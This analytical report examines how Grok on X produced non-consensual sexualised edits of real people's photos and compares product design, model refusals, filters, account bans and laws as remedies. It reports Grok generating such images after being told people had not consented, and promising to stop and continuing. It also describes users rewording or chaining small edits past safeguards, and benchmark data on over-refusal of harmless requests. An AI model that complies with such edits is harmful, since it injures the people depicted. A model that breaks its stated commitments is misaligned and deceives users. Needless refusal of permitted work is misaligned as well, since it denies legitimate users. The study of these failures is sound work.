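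This is less of a problem for the design view than it seems, because Thorn's subject is child sexual abuse material, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as an exception to their argument. Such material is harmful whoever asks for it, so a model can refuse without further context. Thorn invites readers to apply its recommendations to intimate images of adults, but there the model would again need to know whether the person shown had consented.

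Model-level protection is also incomplete against AI-generated abuse of children, the area where it makes most sense. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) list fifteen open problems in preventing such abuse in *Position*, a paper from Thorn and Carnegie Mellon University. One is that image models can combine things they have learned separately. To demonstrate this with harmless material, the researchers trained models on pictures of blond people and separate pictures of people wearing glasses. The models could then produce blond people in glasses, although none of the training pictures showed one. A model might therefore still be able to produce abusive images even if developers deleted every such image from its training data. Developers can't easily check for this because deliberately generating such images is illegal in the United States, so they test with stand-ins or don't test at all.

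The Safety by Design programme run by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, is closer to the design view. It holds providers responsible for users' safety, and asks them to give users control and to be open about how they enforce their rules. It advises them to set privacy and safety controls to the most protective level by default, offer people tools to manage their own safety, and assess a feature's risks before releasing it. A company that followed this advice would presumably not have launched an edit button that worked on everyone's photos from the first day. The Commissioner also acts after harm has occurred, since Australians can report unwanted AI-made nude images of themselves and the regulator has the power to investigate and remove them, as Thorpe notes.

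### Which premises hold up

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the wider system or its setting, that deciding which takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either don't help.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions and say that training models to refuse has its uses. Their premise about context can also guide O'Keefe's case-by-case decisions. The model should refuse if the harm is visible in the output, as with child abuse material, but if the harm depends on facts that the output doesn't show, the main defence has to be something other than refusal. The harm in most sexualised edits of adults' photos depends on such facts, so the premise holds there despite O'Keefe's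 objection, though not as a rule for all misuse.

The claim that the model lacks context is weaker, at least on X. Grok was replying in public threads, where the photo, the account that posted it and the account asking for the edit were all on record. Fontana and colleagues want platforms to check the whole conversation, including the source picture and the requested edit, before publishing anything. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about giving a model more personal data, but that is a weak objection here because X already holds the data this check would need.

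Grok sometimes kept making images of people after being told that they had not consented. According to Landers and colleagues, Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk and is suing xAI, says that Grok confirmed she did not consent, promised to stop, and went on making pictures of her. Truthdig cites a Reuters report from February that Grok still made sexualised images after users said that the people in them had not agreed. In these cases the model ignored what it had been told, which partly supports the argument for a better model. But a chatbot's promise in one thread may not carry over to the next, so a setting on her account, which is a product feature, would have given St. Clair a dependable way to say no.

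*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a different source of context: verifying users through identity checks or institutional affiliation. This could work well for checking that someone asking about a dangerous pathogen is a qualified biologist. It helps less with photographs, because knowing who is asking rarely settles whether the person in the picture agreed.

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion also needs adjusting for harassment. An email scanner stops a phishing message before its target reads it. On X, the nearest equivalent for most targets has been the reporting system, which they can use only once the picture is public and they have probably seen it. To spare the target, a defence outside the model has to work before publication. Making pictures private by default would do that, as would a filter that could read the thread. The conclusion is therefore still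 a reason not to rely on the model, but it gives no reason to prefer product design to filters.

The attacker in the phishing example hides the plan by splitting it up, so a refusal is little obstacle, whereas many of Grok's users on X simply typed what they wanted under a post. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training models to refuse can create friction for casual misusers. If most harassers are casual, that is a large concession, and refusals could achieve more against harassment than one would expect from the phishing example. This doesn't count against design, since people who act on impulse may also give up when they have to find another app.

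Design restrictions also affect people who aren't harassing anyone. In the sample that Fontana and colleagues collected, about 97% of the conversations in which Grok made an image were not confirmed as NSII, so switching off image-making would have blocked roughly 32 other conversations for every confirmed one. Narrower restrictions would disrupt fewer other uses. A private default would leave every edit available, but a rule limiting people to their own photos would stop satirists, meme-makers and anyone touching up a friend's wedding pictures.

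Refusals and filters also have drawbacks. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* argues that a system that judges only content will turn away some legitimate users and let some harmful requests through, wherever the company draws the line. Thorn recommends an appeals process for people whom automated checks wrongly flag. These errors affect people whose requests resemble abuse, such as the performers editing their own pictures, while a product restriction takes the same known feature away from everybody. Removing a one-tap edit button from strangers' photos seems to cause little inconvenience, because people with a good reason to edit a picture can save it and open another program. Abusers can do that too, but they would then have to find their own way to get the result to the target.

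## The view that model refusals and filters are the main lever

When X put an edit button on other people's photos, anyone could already alter pictures of strangers with Google's Gemini or OpenAI's ChatGPT, but only Grok filled a social network with sexualised images. Supporters of the guardrail view think the main reason is that Grok complied with requests for them. In June 2026, IBTimes UK quoted Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, as saying that X and Grok had made some changes but still fell short of other mainstream tools. Supporters think a company with good refusals and filters can put its image tool almost anywhere without taking the feature away from people who use it harmlessly.

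### From training data to account bans

A company can start preventing abuse when it chooses a model's training data. OpenAI uses classifiers to reduce explicit material in its training data and filters out some personal information. Google DeepMind filters and labels its data to make harmful outputs less likely. Filtering has limits because image models can combine things they learned separately.

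The company then trains the model to refuse some requests. xAI (2026) describes this training in the model card for Grok 4.20, the developer's account of how it built and tested the model. Grok first learned from worked examples of reasoning about the refusal policy. It then went through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, on a mix of harmful and harmless requests. The harmless requests matter because a model rewarded only for refusing would learn to refuse too much. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) describes the same two kinds of training in its model card for the image model better known as Nano Banana 2.

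Filters screen each request before generation and each finished picture before the user sees it. For Images 2.5, released in September 2026, OpenAI says it also analyses the photo and the instruction together to catch malicious edits. Either can be harmless alone. An instruction about clothing, for example, is unremarkable if the photo shows a shop mannequin but may be malicious if it shows a real person.

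OpenAI's tests of the earlier Images 2.0 show the benefit of using more than one check. In the standard mode, the image check alone would have caught 87.3% of the violating pictures, and the prompt check alone 77.2%. Together they caught 96.1%. If the two checks failed independently, they would have missed 2.9%. They actually missed 3.9%, so some cases were hard for both.

The last step is to act against the account. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) reports that OpenAI told WIRED it bans users who make explicit deepfakes. Without this step, a filter is weaker than its error rate suggests, because a blocked user can keep trying. About 1.1% of OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompts produced a violating image from one of the Images 2.5 models. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, a user would have roughly even odds of getting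 at least one violating image in 63 attempts. Suspending the account after a handful of blocked requests would stop the user well before then.

### Many editors, one flood

Google's first Nano Banana model went viral in August 2025, four months before X's edit button (Raisinghani, *Nano Banana 2*, 2026). The tools have improved since. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) found that Images 2.5 was much better at preserving people's likeness, and OpenAI warns that, without safeguards, the added realism could allow more convincing sexual deepfakes.

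Google and OpenAI also offer capable image editing, but neither has had anything on record like the volume of sexualised images that The New York Times measured on X in early January. This suggests that capable editing alone is not enough to produce that volume.

xAI had made different choices well before then. In August 2025, PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) described Grok Imagine as a generator that lacked many guardrails and celebrated the fact, although it seemed to have some extra restrictions for real people. In the model card for Grok 4.1, published six weeks before the edit button, xAI (2025) gives examples of what its input filters reject: bioweapons, chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. Sexualised images of adults are not among them. The list may be incomplete, but it suggests where the company's attention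 was.

In May 2025, an investigative report showed that Grok was digitally undressing people in public replies. Grok then began to decline similar requests, according to Digital Camera World. Users could still call Grok into any thread, so the improvement presumably came from the model or its filters. The improvement was either inconsistent or temporary, since users were publicly complaining about the same problem in June.

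One weakness in comparing Grok with Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT is that researchers could count Grok's images because they were public, but no outsider knows how many abusive images people make privately with the other two. A fairer test would give each chatbot the same requests in private chats.

### The Reuters tests

Reuters did roughly that between 14 and 16 January 2026, while X was announcing its new limits. Nine reporters uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and one another to the Grok chatbot and asked it to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. Reuters published the results on 3 February in *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, and the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* has the full account.

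The reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, made up a scenario for each request, telling Grok that the photo showed a friend, a colleague or a stranger who had not agreed to the edit. Grok made the image in 45 of 55 cases (82%). In 31 of those 45, the reporters had also warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. One reporter told Grok that the man in the photo had been abused as a child, and later that he had seen the pictures and was crying, but Grok kept making them.

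On 27 and 28 January the reporters tried another 43 requests, and Grok carried out 29 (67%). Grok may have become less compliant, but a drop of this size could easily be chance in samples this small. X and xAI did not say whether they had changed anything between the two rounds.

Grok failed to comply 24 times in all, but it sent a message calling the request inappropriate only seven times. In other cases it gave no reply, returned a generic error, or made pictures of different, apparently invented people. Reuters could not always tell why. Some of these failures may have been deliberate safeguards and others ordinary faults.

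The reporters put identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined every time, usually with a warning about non-consensual content.

These tests are the best evidence for the guardrail view because they excluded most of the features peculiar to X. The reporters used a chatbot and supplied the photos themselves, with no public thread and no edit button under a stranger's post, and Grok still complied most of the time. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the tests did not measure how any of the systems handle those requests.

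### Bikini edits from Gemini and ChatGPT

Weeks earlier, WIRED had found that two of the same rivals, Gemini and ChatGPT, were much less strict. In limited tests, basic requests in English were enough to make them turn photos of fully clothed women into bikini pictures, Mwende reports. WIRED also found Reddit users trading advice on doing this with Gemini. One had posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked for a bikini version, which another user supplied. Reddit removed the request and the image, and banned the forum.

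Google replied that its policies prohibit sexually explicit content, a category that may not cover a bikini. OpenAI said it had loosened some guardrails earlier in 2025 for adult bodies in non-sexual situations, but still banned users from altering another person's likeness without consent.

The results most likely differed because the Reuters reporters disclosed the lack of consent, which a model usually can't detect. Real harassers have no reason to disclose that, or to mention that the target is a survivor of sexual violence. ChatGPT cited consent when it refused, and Llama cited the distress that an image could cause a survivor.

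There are other possible reasons. Google and OpenAI may have tightened their filters after the outcry over Grok in early January. Reuters also asked for provocative or humiliating poses, which are easier to recognise as abuse than a change into swimwear. To separate these explanations, someone would have to send each system the same photos and edit requests with and without the statement about consent. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

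If the statement did make the difference, the Reuters tests reflect even worse on Grok, which failed despite having all the information it needed to refuse. They are also less reassuring about the other systems. Their perfect record on openly abusive requests probably shows them at their best, and they may well refuse less often when a request doesn't mention the abuse. When WIRED tested Gemini again in June 2026, using requests that had worked on Grok, the results were mixed.

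### Error rates in the companies' own documents

OpenAI publishes the most detailed failure rates. In its September 2026 tests of two Images 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare, it counted how often a deliberately difficult prompt led to a violating image that the user would have seen.

| Model | All categories | Sexual | "Other", including compromising depictions of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 1.09% | 0.52% | 1.64% |
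| Images 2.5 Flare | 1.41% | 1.04% | 1.53% |
| Images 2.0 | 1.64% | 2.07% | 2.08% |

None of these gives the failure rate for images of real people. The last column comes closest, but it also covers religious satire, attempts to trick the system, and other things. OpenAI also doesn't report how many of the prompts asked to edit an uploaded photo.

The figures for sexual prompts probably rest on very few failures. They are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, of which one got past Sunburst, two past Flare and four past the older model. A single failure in 193 is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 3%. OpenAI notes that none of the differences between the new models and the older one on this measure is statistically significant.

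Google DeepMind's February 2026 card for Nano Banana 2 lists the company's safety policies and types of safeguard but gives no failure rates. The company's *Model cards* index lists a newer card, for Nano Banana 2.1, dated 6 October. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) covers a model that can read images but produces only text, so its refusal tests do not cover image editing.

Outside researchers have filled some of the gap. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave Google's Nano Banana Pro a safety score of 60% on standard test prompts and 54% on prompts designed to get round its safeguards. ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 dropped from about 48% to 20%. These tests used written descriptions, so they measure how well a system refuses to invent a harmful picture, not how well it protects a person in an existing one.

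### How editing systems weigh words and pictures

In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built EditSafetyBench, an image-editing benchmark of 660 images in eleven risk categories, such as violence, hate and sexual content. Each category has equal numbers of safe and unsafe images. They paired every image with the same nine instructions: three neutral (such as adjusting the brightness), three that would make the image safer (such as blurring private details), and three that asked for something harmful. Because the wording was the same for every image, any difference in how a system treated two images had to come from the images themselves.

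The researchers tested Gemini, GPT and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen editor. One was a hosted service, and the other was a closely related model that anyone can download and run without the service's filters.

| Share of requests blocked | Gemini | GPT | Qwen, hosted | Qwen, downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction, any image | 87.1% | 81.6% | 7.2% | 0% |
| Neutral instruction, unsafe image | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
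| Edits that a system should allow | 14.0% | 11.5% | 4.7% | 0% |

Gemini's and GPT's refusals depended mainly on the wording of the instruction rather than on the image. When the instruction was harmful, the share of requests they allowed differed by less than half a percentage point between safe and unsafe images. GPT blocked one harmful instruction every time but allowed another in a third of cases, although an automated scorer rated the two as equally risky. Yang and colleagues suspect that particular keywords triggered the block. This fits the idea that the Reuters reporters' remarks about consent helped trigger refusals.

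Sexual images were the main exception. Gemini allowed 24.4% of edits to unsafe sexual images and 65.2% of edits to safe images in the same category. GPT allowed 14.8% and 60.4%, respectively. The researchers attribute this to detectors for sexual content, which companies have used for over a decade.

Those detectors are most useful when a picture is already sexual. A harasser usually starts with an ordinary photo, so the upload looks harmless and protection depends on checking the instruction and the finished image. In a further test of the nine instructions on 200 everyday photos, Gemini blocked 88.8% of the harmful edits, but GPT blocked only 68.5%.

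The two Qwen systems show that a filter can block harmful edits even when the model itself doesn't refuse them. The downloaded version never refused anything, while the hosted version blocked 61.9% of edits to unsafe sexual images. This supports the case for filters, though people can avoid them by downloading the model.

EditSafetyBench tested older models (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1 Mini), so newer ones may do better. It also recorded only whether a system returned an image, so some of the harmful requests it counted as allowed may have produced harmless pictures. *FVH-Bench* (2026) covers eleven generators, most of them newer, including Grok Imagine Image 2.0. It scores refusals separately from how fully each image carries out the harmful request.

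*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports that Google's Nano Banana would not generate explicit harmful content. The researchers therefore had to drop half of their plan for making test material, which was to turn safe pictures into harmful ones.

### Abuse made of small edits

Explicit content is easier to filter. Fontana and colleagues sorted the 1,526 conversations they confirmed as NSII into eleven overlapping types of request. In 42.2% of them, the user openly asked Grok to remove clothing or expose more skin. A competent text filter should catch most of these requests, so a good part of the abuse on X resulted from poor guardrails rather than from a deep limit on what guardrails can do.

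Other requests are harder to recognise. The most common, in 60.4% of conversations, was to make the person's clothing more revealing, which can mean a small change to a neckline. Some users changed the fabric or its transparency (14.7%), enlarged a part of the body (10.3%), altered the cut of a garment (9.9%) or changed the face (5.1%). In 28.4% of conversations, the user wanted a particular costume. These users typically attached a picture of it alongside the photo of the target, and the text and each picture may be innocent on their own.

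Only 5.2% of the conversations involved a specific request for swimwear. X had announced in January that Grok would no longer put real people in revealing clothing "such as bikinis". The low figure would make sense if the new safeguard worked for bikinis but missed many other garments. This is a guess, because nobody measured the mix of requests in January.

Three quarters of the conversations combined two or more types of request. A filter that judges each edit separately can approve every step towards a picture it would have rejected as a single request. If it compares each result only with the previous one, each change will look small. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, tests for this with sequences of four edits and judges the final image regardless of the user's intent.

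Even a check on the final image can miss the abuse. A picture of a woman in a low-cut dress doesn't break any rules by itself. It becomes NSII because she is a real person who was wearing something else and didn't agree to the change. A filter therefore has to compare the result with the original photo and apply a limit on how much sexualisation is allowed.

Three of the researchers independently labelled the same 200 conversations. They mostly agreed, but sometimes differed on whether an image was intimate or whether an edit had made it more so. They also had trouble telling whether some pictures showed real people.

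A company could avoid some of these judgements with a blunt rule, such as refusing any edit that makes a real person's clothes more revealing. This would cover the most common type of request on X, but it would also block some edits wanted by the fashion trade and by people editing photos of themselves.

### Harmless requests that guardrails block

A system over-refuses when it blocks requests that it should allow. In EditSafetyBench, Gemini blocked 14.0% of the acceptable edits and GPT blocked 11.5%. The rates for everyday photos were only 3.6% and 0.7%, so over-refusal is concentrated among pictures that resemble risky ones. Both systems also blocked about a fifth of the requests to make an unsafe image safer, even though requests such as blurring a face or hiding an injury are meant to reduce harm.

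Over-refusal varies a great deal between companies. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a study of stereotypes in AI images, Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for GPT Image 2. For requests about race, Nano Banana 2's rate was 44.0%. It also repeatedly refused some neutral requests, including one about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people.

GPT Image 2 oddly refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital, according to *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for interactive storytelling. *The Violation State* (2026) describes a chatbot that refused 116 of 120 ordinary image requests in threads with an earlier content violation, including a picture of a coffee cup in all 30 threads. It refused none of 40 requests in threads without a violation.

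Stricter rules on clothing would mostly affect people who work with it. Someone from the lingerie and sleepwear industry complains in *Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, that the filter keeps blocking ordinary product pictures. Complaints like this give companies a reason to loosen their guardrails. OpenAI's 2025 change on adult bodies in non-sexual situations may have been a response to such pressure, and may have allowed the bikini edits that WIRED found.

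Even so, guardrails can block far fewer harmless requests than removing a feature does. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 image requests are abusive, which is close to the share of NSII that Fontana and colleagues found among Grok's image conversations. At the rates Yang and colleagues measured on everyday photos, Gemini's safeguards would stop about 27 of the 30 and wrongly block 35 harmless requests. GPT's would stop about 21 and wrongly block 7. Removing image generation would block all 30 abusive requests and all 970 harmless ones. However, the benchmark's harmful instructions were blunter than many of the edits on X, so both systems would probably catch fewer abusive requests in practice.

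## The view that the person who makes the request is responsible

Product restrictions and guardrails both inconvenience people who have never harassed anyone, so supporters of the user-responsibility view would rather put the burden on the abuser. In early January 2026, an X account called DogeDesigner posted that blaming Grok for inappropriate images was like blaming a pen for bad writing. Musk replied that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to VOI's *Ask Grok to Create Sexual Content, Elon Musk Warns Users*. X's safety team repeated the warning on 3 January. It threatened permanent suspensions and cooperation with the police, and did not apologize for what Grok could do, according to *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*.

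The warning covered only "illegal" content, but the companies' own rules prohibit more. X prohibits "graphic objectification" of a person without their consent, as DiResta and Szóka (2026) point out in *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability*. SpaceXSI, which now runs Grok, forbids users to undress real people or alter their likeness to show them in an intimate or sexual context. Under SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 14 August, anyone who does so can lose their account.

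### The argument from a general-purpose tool

DogeDesigner's pen comparison is a crude version of a reasonable argument. An image generator has many uses, most of them harmless, and societies usually punish people who misuse a tool instead of severely limiting it for everyone.

xAI makes this argument in its lawsuit against Minnesota. Since 1 August 2026 a Minnesota law has barred companies from letting users create realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate body parts when the original photo did not. xAI says the law restricts speech that the US Constitution protects. Its complaint describes kindergarten teachers using Grok Imagine to make dinosaur colouring pages, a passage that the state quotes with some sarcasm in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion* (2026).

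The US Justice Department has sided with xAI, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). But a district judge refused in September to suspend the law, partly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that an appeals court put the law on hold on 2 October while the case continues. No court has yet decided whether the law is constitutional.

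Minnesota answers that any free-speech interest belongs to Grok's users, because a company that makes a tool is not itself speaking. It adds that xAI has offered no evidence of how common harmless uses are compared with abusive ones. Fontana and colleagues have since provided some evidence on this. Of the 19,998 people in their sample who asked Grok for an image, 839 (4.2%) had at least one confirmed case of NSII.

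That figure is a good argument against switching off image generation altogether, but a weaker one against Minnesota's law, which still allows the dinosaur pictures and bans a kind of picture that xAI says it already forbids. Harmless users would lose out only if xAI had to make its safeguards strict enough to block other pictures too. That could well happen, since image editors already often refuse acceptable requests, but xAI would have to show that it would.

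Civil-liberties advocates make more careful versions of the argument. FIRE, a US free-speech group, called AI "an integral and pervasive tool for communication" in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), though the case was about a chatbot, not image abuse. DiResta and Szóka are scathing about Musk, but they note that removing X and Grok from app stores would also block much legitimate expression. They expect heavy penalties for every missed image to make platforms delete lawful material. Even so, they call for safeguards against abuse, not just punishment for users.

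The comparison with a pen also leaves out that Grok can refuse a request and that it has published its output on X, under the target's photo, many thousands of times.

### A few prolific users and many occasional ones

If a handful of people made most of the images, X could stop most of the abuse by removing those users. Fontana and colleagues found that cases were somewhat concentrated among repeat users. Of the 839 users with a confirmed case, 170 had more than one, and they accounted for 857 of the 1,526 cases (56.2%). The nine most active users accounted for 309 cases, about a fifth of the total and an average of 34 each.

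The other 669 users each had one case. If X had removed the nine most active users before the study began, about 80% of the cases would have remained.

For *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British research organisation, studied the busiest requesters during the January surge. It collected 1,625 requests for abusive edits that X users made in one hour on 7 January 2026. It found them by keyword search, so the sample cannot show how common abuse was. More than half of the requests used similar or repeated wording, and requests about men were often meant to ridicule them, for example by making them look fat or dressing them as terrorists. CIR took the repetition in those requests as a sign of pile-ons and coordinated harassment.

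CIR says it found full or partial location data for 20 of the most prolific accounts, although its table gives a place for only 16. Five of these were apparently in the United States, one of them using an app from Russia, and two were in Canada. The rest were in countries including Argentina and Indonesia, with only one in Britain and one in the European Union. CIR had suspected that people were opening new accounts to avoid responsibility, but only six of the 20 had joined in 2025. Owners of the older accounts may have had followers and a history on X to lose, which would make a threat of suspension more effective.

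### Which acts are crimes

Whether a user has committed a crime depends on where they are, what the image shows and whether they made it, asked for it or shared it. Sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere, while the law on sexual images of adults is less consistent. US courts have protected some wholly invented images of children, but several federal appeals courts have ruled that this protection does not cover images made by altering photos of real children, according to DiResta and Szóka.

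| What the user does with an intimate deepfake of an adult | England and Wales | US federal law | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares it | Crime | Crime to publish it knowingly | Member states must make some sharing a crime by June 2027 |
| Creates it but keeps it private | Crime | Not covered by the Take It Down Act | No requirement |
| Asks for it | Crime | Not covered by the Take It Down Act | No requirement |

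In England and Wales, the Online Safety Act made sharing such images a crime. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added offences of creating or requesting them, which took effect in early 2026. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 punishes publication, and many states have their own laws. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise publishing manipulated material that makes someone appear to engage in sexually explicit activities, if doing so is likely to cause serious harm. CIR also lists the EU's Digital Services Act among the laws users may be breaking, but that act places its duties on platforms.

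US states have a particular reason to hold individuals responsible. In an interview about election deepfakes, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein said that states can regulate the people who create and spread them, but only the federal government can regulate platforms. The obstacle for states is Section 230, a federal law from the 1990s, according to MPR News' *Elon Musk's social media platform X sues Minnesota over political deepfake ban* (2025).

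When a user invokes Grok in a thread, the picture appears under Grok's account and not the user's, which complicates applying a law against publishing. A defendant in the United States could argue that Grok was the publisher, while prosecutors could reply that the user caused the publication. DiResta and Szóka think it would be hard to prove that the platform knew about a particular image. In its warning, X treats the requester as the uploader, but this applies only under X's rules and would not decide a criminal case.

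The larger gap is in which images count as intimate. The US act covers nudity and sexual acts, so an ordinary bikini edit falls outside it. DiResta and Szóka think even the bikini pictures users made of a 14-year-old actress probably do not legally count as child sexual abuse material. English law is broader and includes images of breasts, buttocks or genitals covered only by underwear or visible through wet or transparent clothing. CIR says such images were the most common kind in its data. It is less certain that English law covers images of people in swimwear, since people wear it in public.

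An image can be deeply humiliating without nudity. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X in November 2026 over pictures that users had Grok make from a photo of her in a fur coat and hijab. She alleges that some put her in bikinis or lingerie, one removed her hijab, and others had a racial slur written on her forehead, according to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). The court has not tested her claims. A law on intimate images might cover the lingerie pictures but would not normally cover the removal of her hijab or the slur.

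### Arrests so far

In July 2026 xAI gave the first figures for its enforcement when it sued a user, Terry Harwood of South Carolina. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* reports that the company said it had suspended more than 52,000 accounts and sent more than 73,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, leading to nearly 250 arrests in 2026. That is about one arrest for every 200 suspended accounts. The ratio may improve as investigations proceed, and one person can hold several accounts.

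Police had already arrested Harwood and three other men on charges of sexually exploiting minors, as Maruf reports in *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*. xAI says that Harwood opened accounts under false identities and that, when Grok refused his requests, he kept rewording them until he got round the safeguards. He allegedly uploaded photos of adults and children to two accounts from 8 December to 18 February, according to Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. If xAI's account is right, Harwood bears much of the responsibility, but he was also able to keep trying for up to ten weeks even though Grok was refusing his requests.

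In another case, police traced a man who had allegedly made sexual images of his stepdaughter and traded them online. He died by suicide two days after they searched his devices and charged him. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a lawyer for the stepdaughter, who is now suing xAI, says police told her the man used Grok because it was more responsive to his requests than other models. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that the choice of tool matters even when the user is held responsible.

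These arrests all concern images of children, where the law is clearest and companies in the United States have an established place to send reports. They provide little evidence of how likely prosecution is for someone who edits a photo to show a colleague in a bikini.

Police also depend on the company for evidence. Plaintiffs in the stepdaughter's lawsuit allege that xAI did not give the authorities enough information about one alleged perpetrator, according to WHYY's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*. In a separate class action, one plaintiff says her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a child, and police have arrested him. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that xAI asked the judge to pause that lawsuit during related criminal proceedings. A California judge refused to pause what appears to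 be the same case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

Another problem is that requests can come faster than the police respond. On 2 January, Reuters counted 102 attempts in ten minutes to have Grok put people in bikinis, as Fatimah reported. Al-Khatahtbeh says she went to the police the next day and that, about nine days later, they advised her to make her X account private. CIR saw some users ask why women had posted photos of themselves. If the police cannot identify or reach the people making the requests, the target has to change her behaviour instead.

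There is also little sign yet that new criminal laws deter people. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cuevas and Ribeiro, which found that a new US regulation did not suppress the making of NSII on three forums used for it. People on those forums are probably more committed than the average Grok user, so the law might still discourage casual abusers.

### What account bans could achieve

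A ban needs no police investigation, works across borders and can punish edits that are lawful but break the platform's rules. If X had banned each user in Fontana and colleagues' sample immediately after that user's first confirmed case, it would have prevented at most 687 of the 1,526 cases, or 45%. Banning users after a second case would have prevented at most 517, or 34%.

Those ceilings may be too low for Grok as a whole. The researchers saw only part of its activity, so some of the 669 users with a single case had probably made other images that the sample missed. But the calculation assumes that X would spot every case at once and that nobody would come back under another name.

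Requiring payment makes it harder for users to return. CIR argues that X's January paywall, despite the criticism it drew, made users traceable through their billing details, although X also accepts cryptocurrency and Grok's website required no login at the time. Traceability alone did not stop the abuse, since all the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed occurred after the paywall was introduced.

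X does not seem to have used bans consistently. According to DiResta and Szóka, it suspended some users in January, mainly for images that were or came close to child sexual abuse material. Yet in February and March, nine users in the sample were each able to publicly make dozens of sexualised images of real people, and the sample may have missed others. X could have found such users by counting the images each one made.

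Automatic bans would be risky, however. Fontana and colleagues' human reviewer rejected 42% of the conversations that their screening model had flagged, so someone at X would have to check each case before closing an account. Checking is easier when the account has a long record, and the reviewer can also consider the target's complaint, which does not yet exist when a filter has to decide.

Bans do least to protect people whom many users each target once. Al-Khatahtbeh says several accounts asked Grok for pictures of her under a single post. If each had been a first-time offender, even an instant ban would have come after the image. In the sample, 839 of the cases (55%) were a user's first. To prevent those, X would have had to stop the request or the picture, or make the threat of a ban credible enough to deter the user from asking.

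## The view that abuse moves elsewhere, so the supply chain is the lever

If X bans someone for using Grok to undress strangers in photos, that person can upload the same photos to a nudifier within minutes. The same could happen if Grok refuses the request or X removes an edit button. Supporters of the supply-chain view therefore doubt that better products or better refusals at large companies will achieve much while other tools remain available. They would rather pressure the businesses that many of those tools depend on, such as app stores, payment companies and search engines.

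### What is available elsewhere

Nudifier websites are the easiest alternative. In 2025, Cassidy Gibson and colleagues published the first systematic audit of these services, summarised in Cui, Wu and Zhang's *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026). The 20 websites in the audit required only an uploaded photo and a click. Their features ranged from undressing a person to showing them in sexual positions, and prices started at six cents an image.

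The market is much larger than 20 sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) lists 181 websites that will make nude images or videos from a photo of a real person. Together they had more than 40 million unique visitors a month, although that total probably counts some people more than once. On 1 April 2026, 163 were accessible from Britain, and only two of those checked that users were adults.

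Bots on messaging apps do the same job inside a chat, usually for paid credits. They are easy to replace. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2025 Reddit thread in which users of a nudifying service on Telegram complained that it had vanished, and one posted a link to an alternative.

The most durable part of the supply is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, where no company can filter their requests or suspend their account. Users adapt these models with small add-on files, some of which let a general image model depict a particular person and can be made from as few as 20 photographs. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes, most of them on the model-sharing site Civitai. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times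 since November 2022. Of more than 2,000 that the researchers examined closely, 96% targeted women, including Instagram users without a large following.

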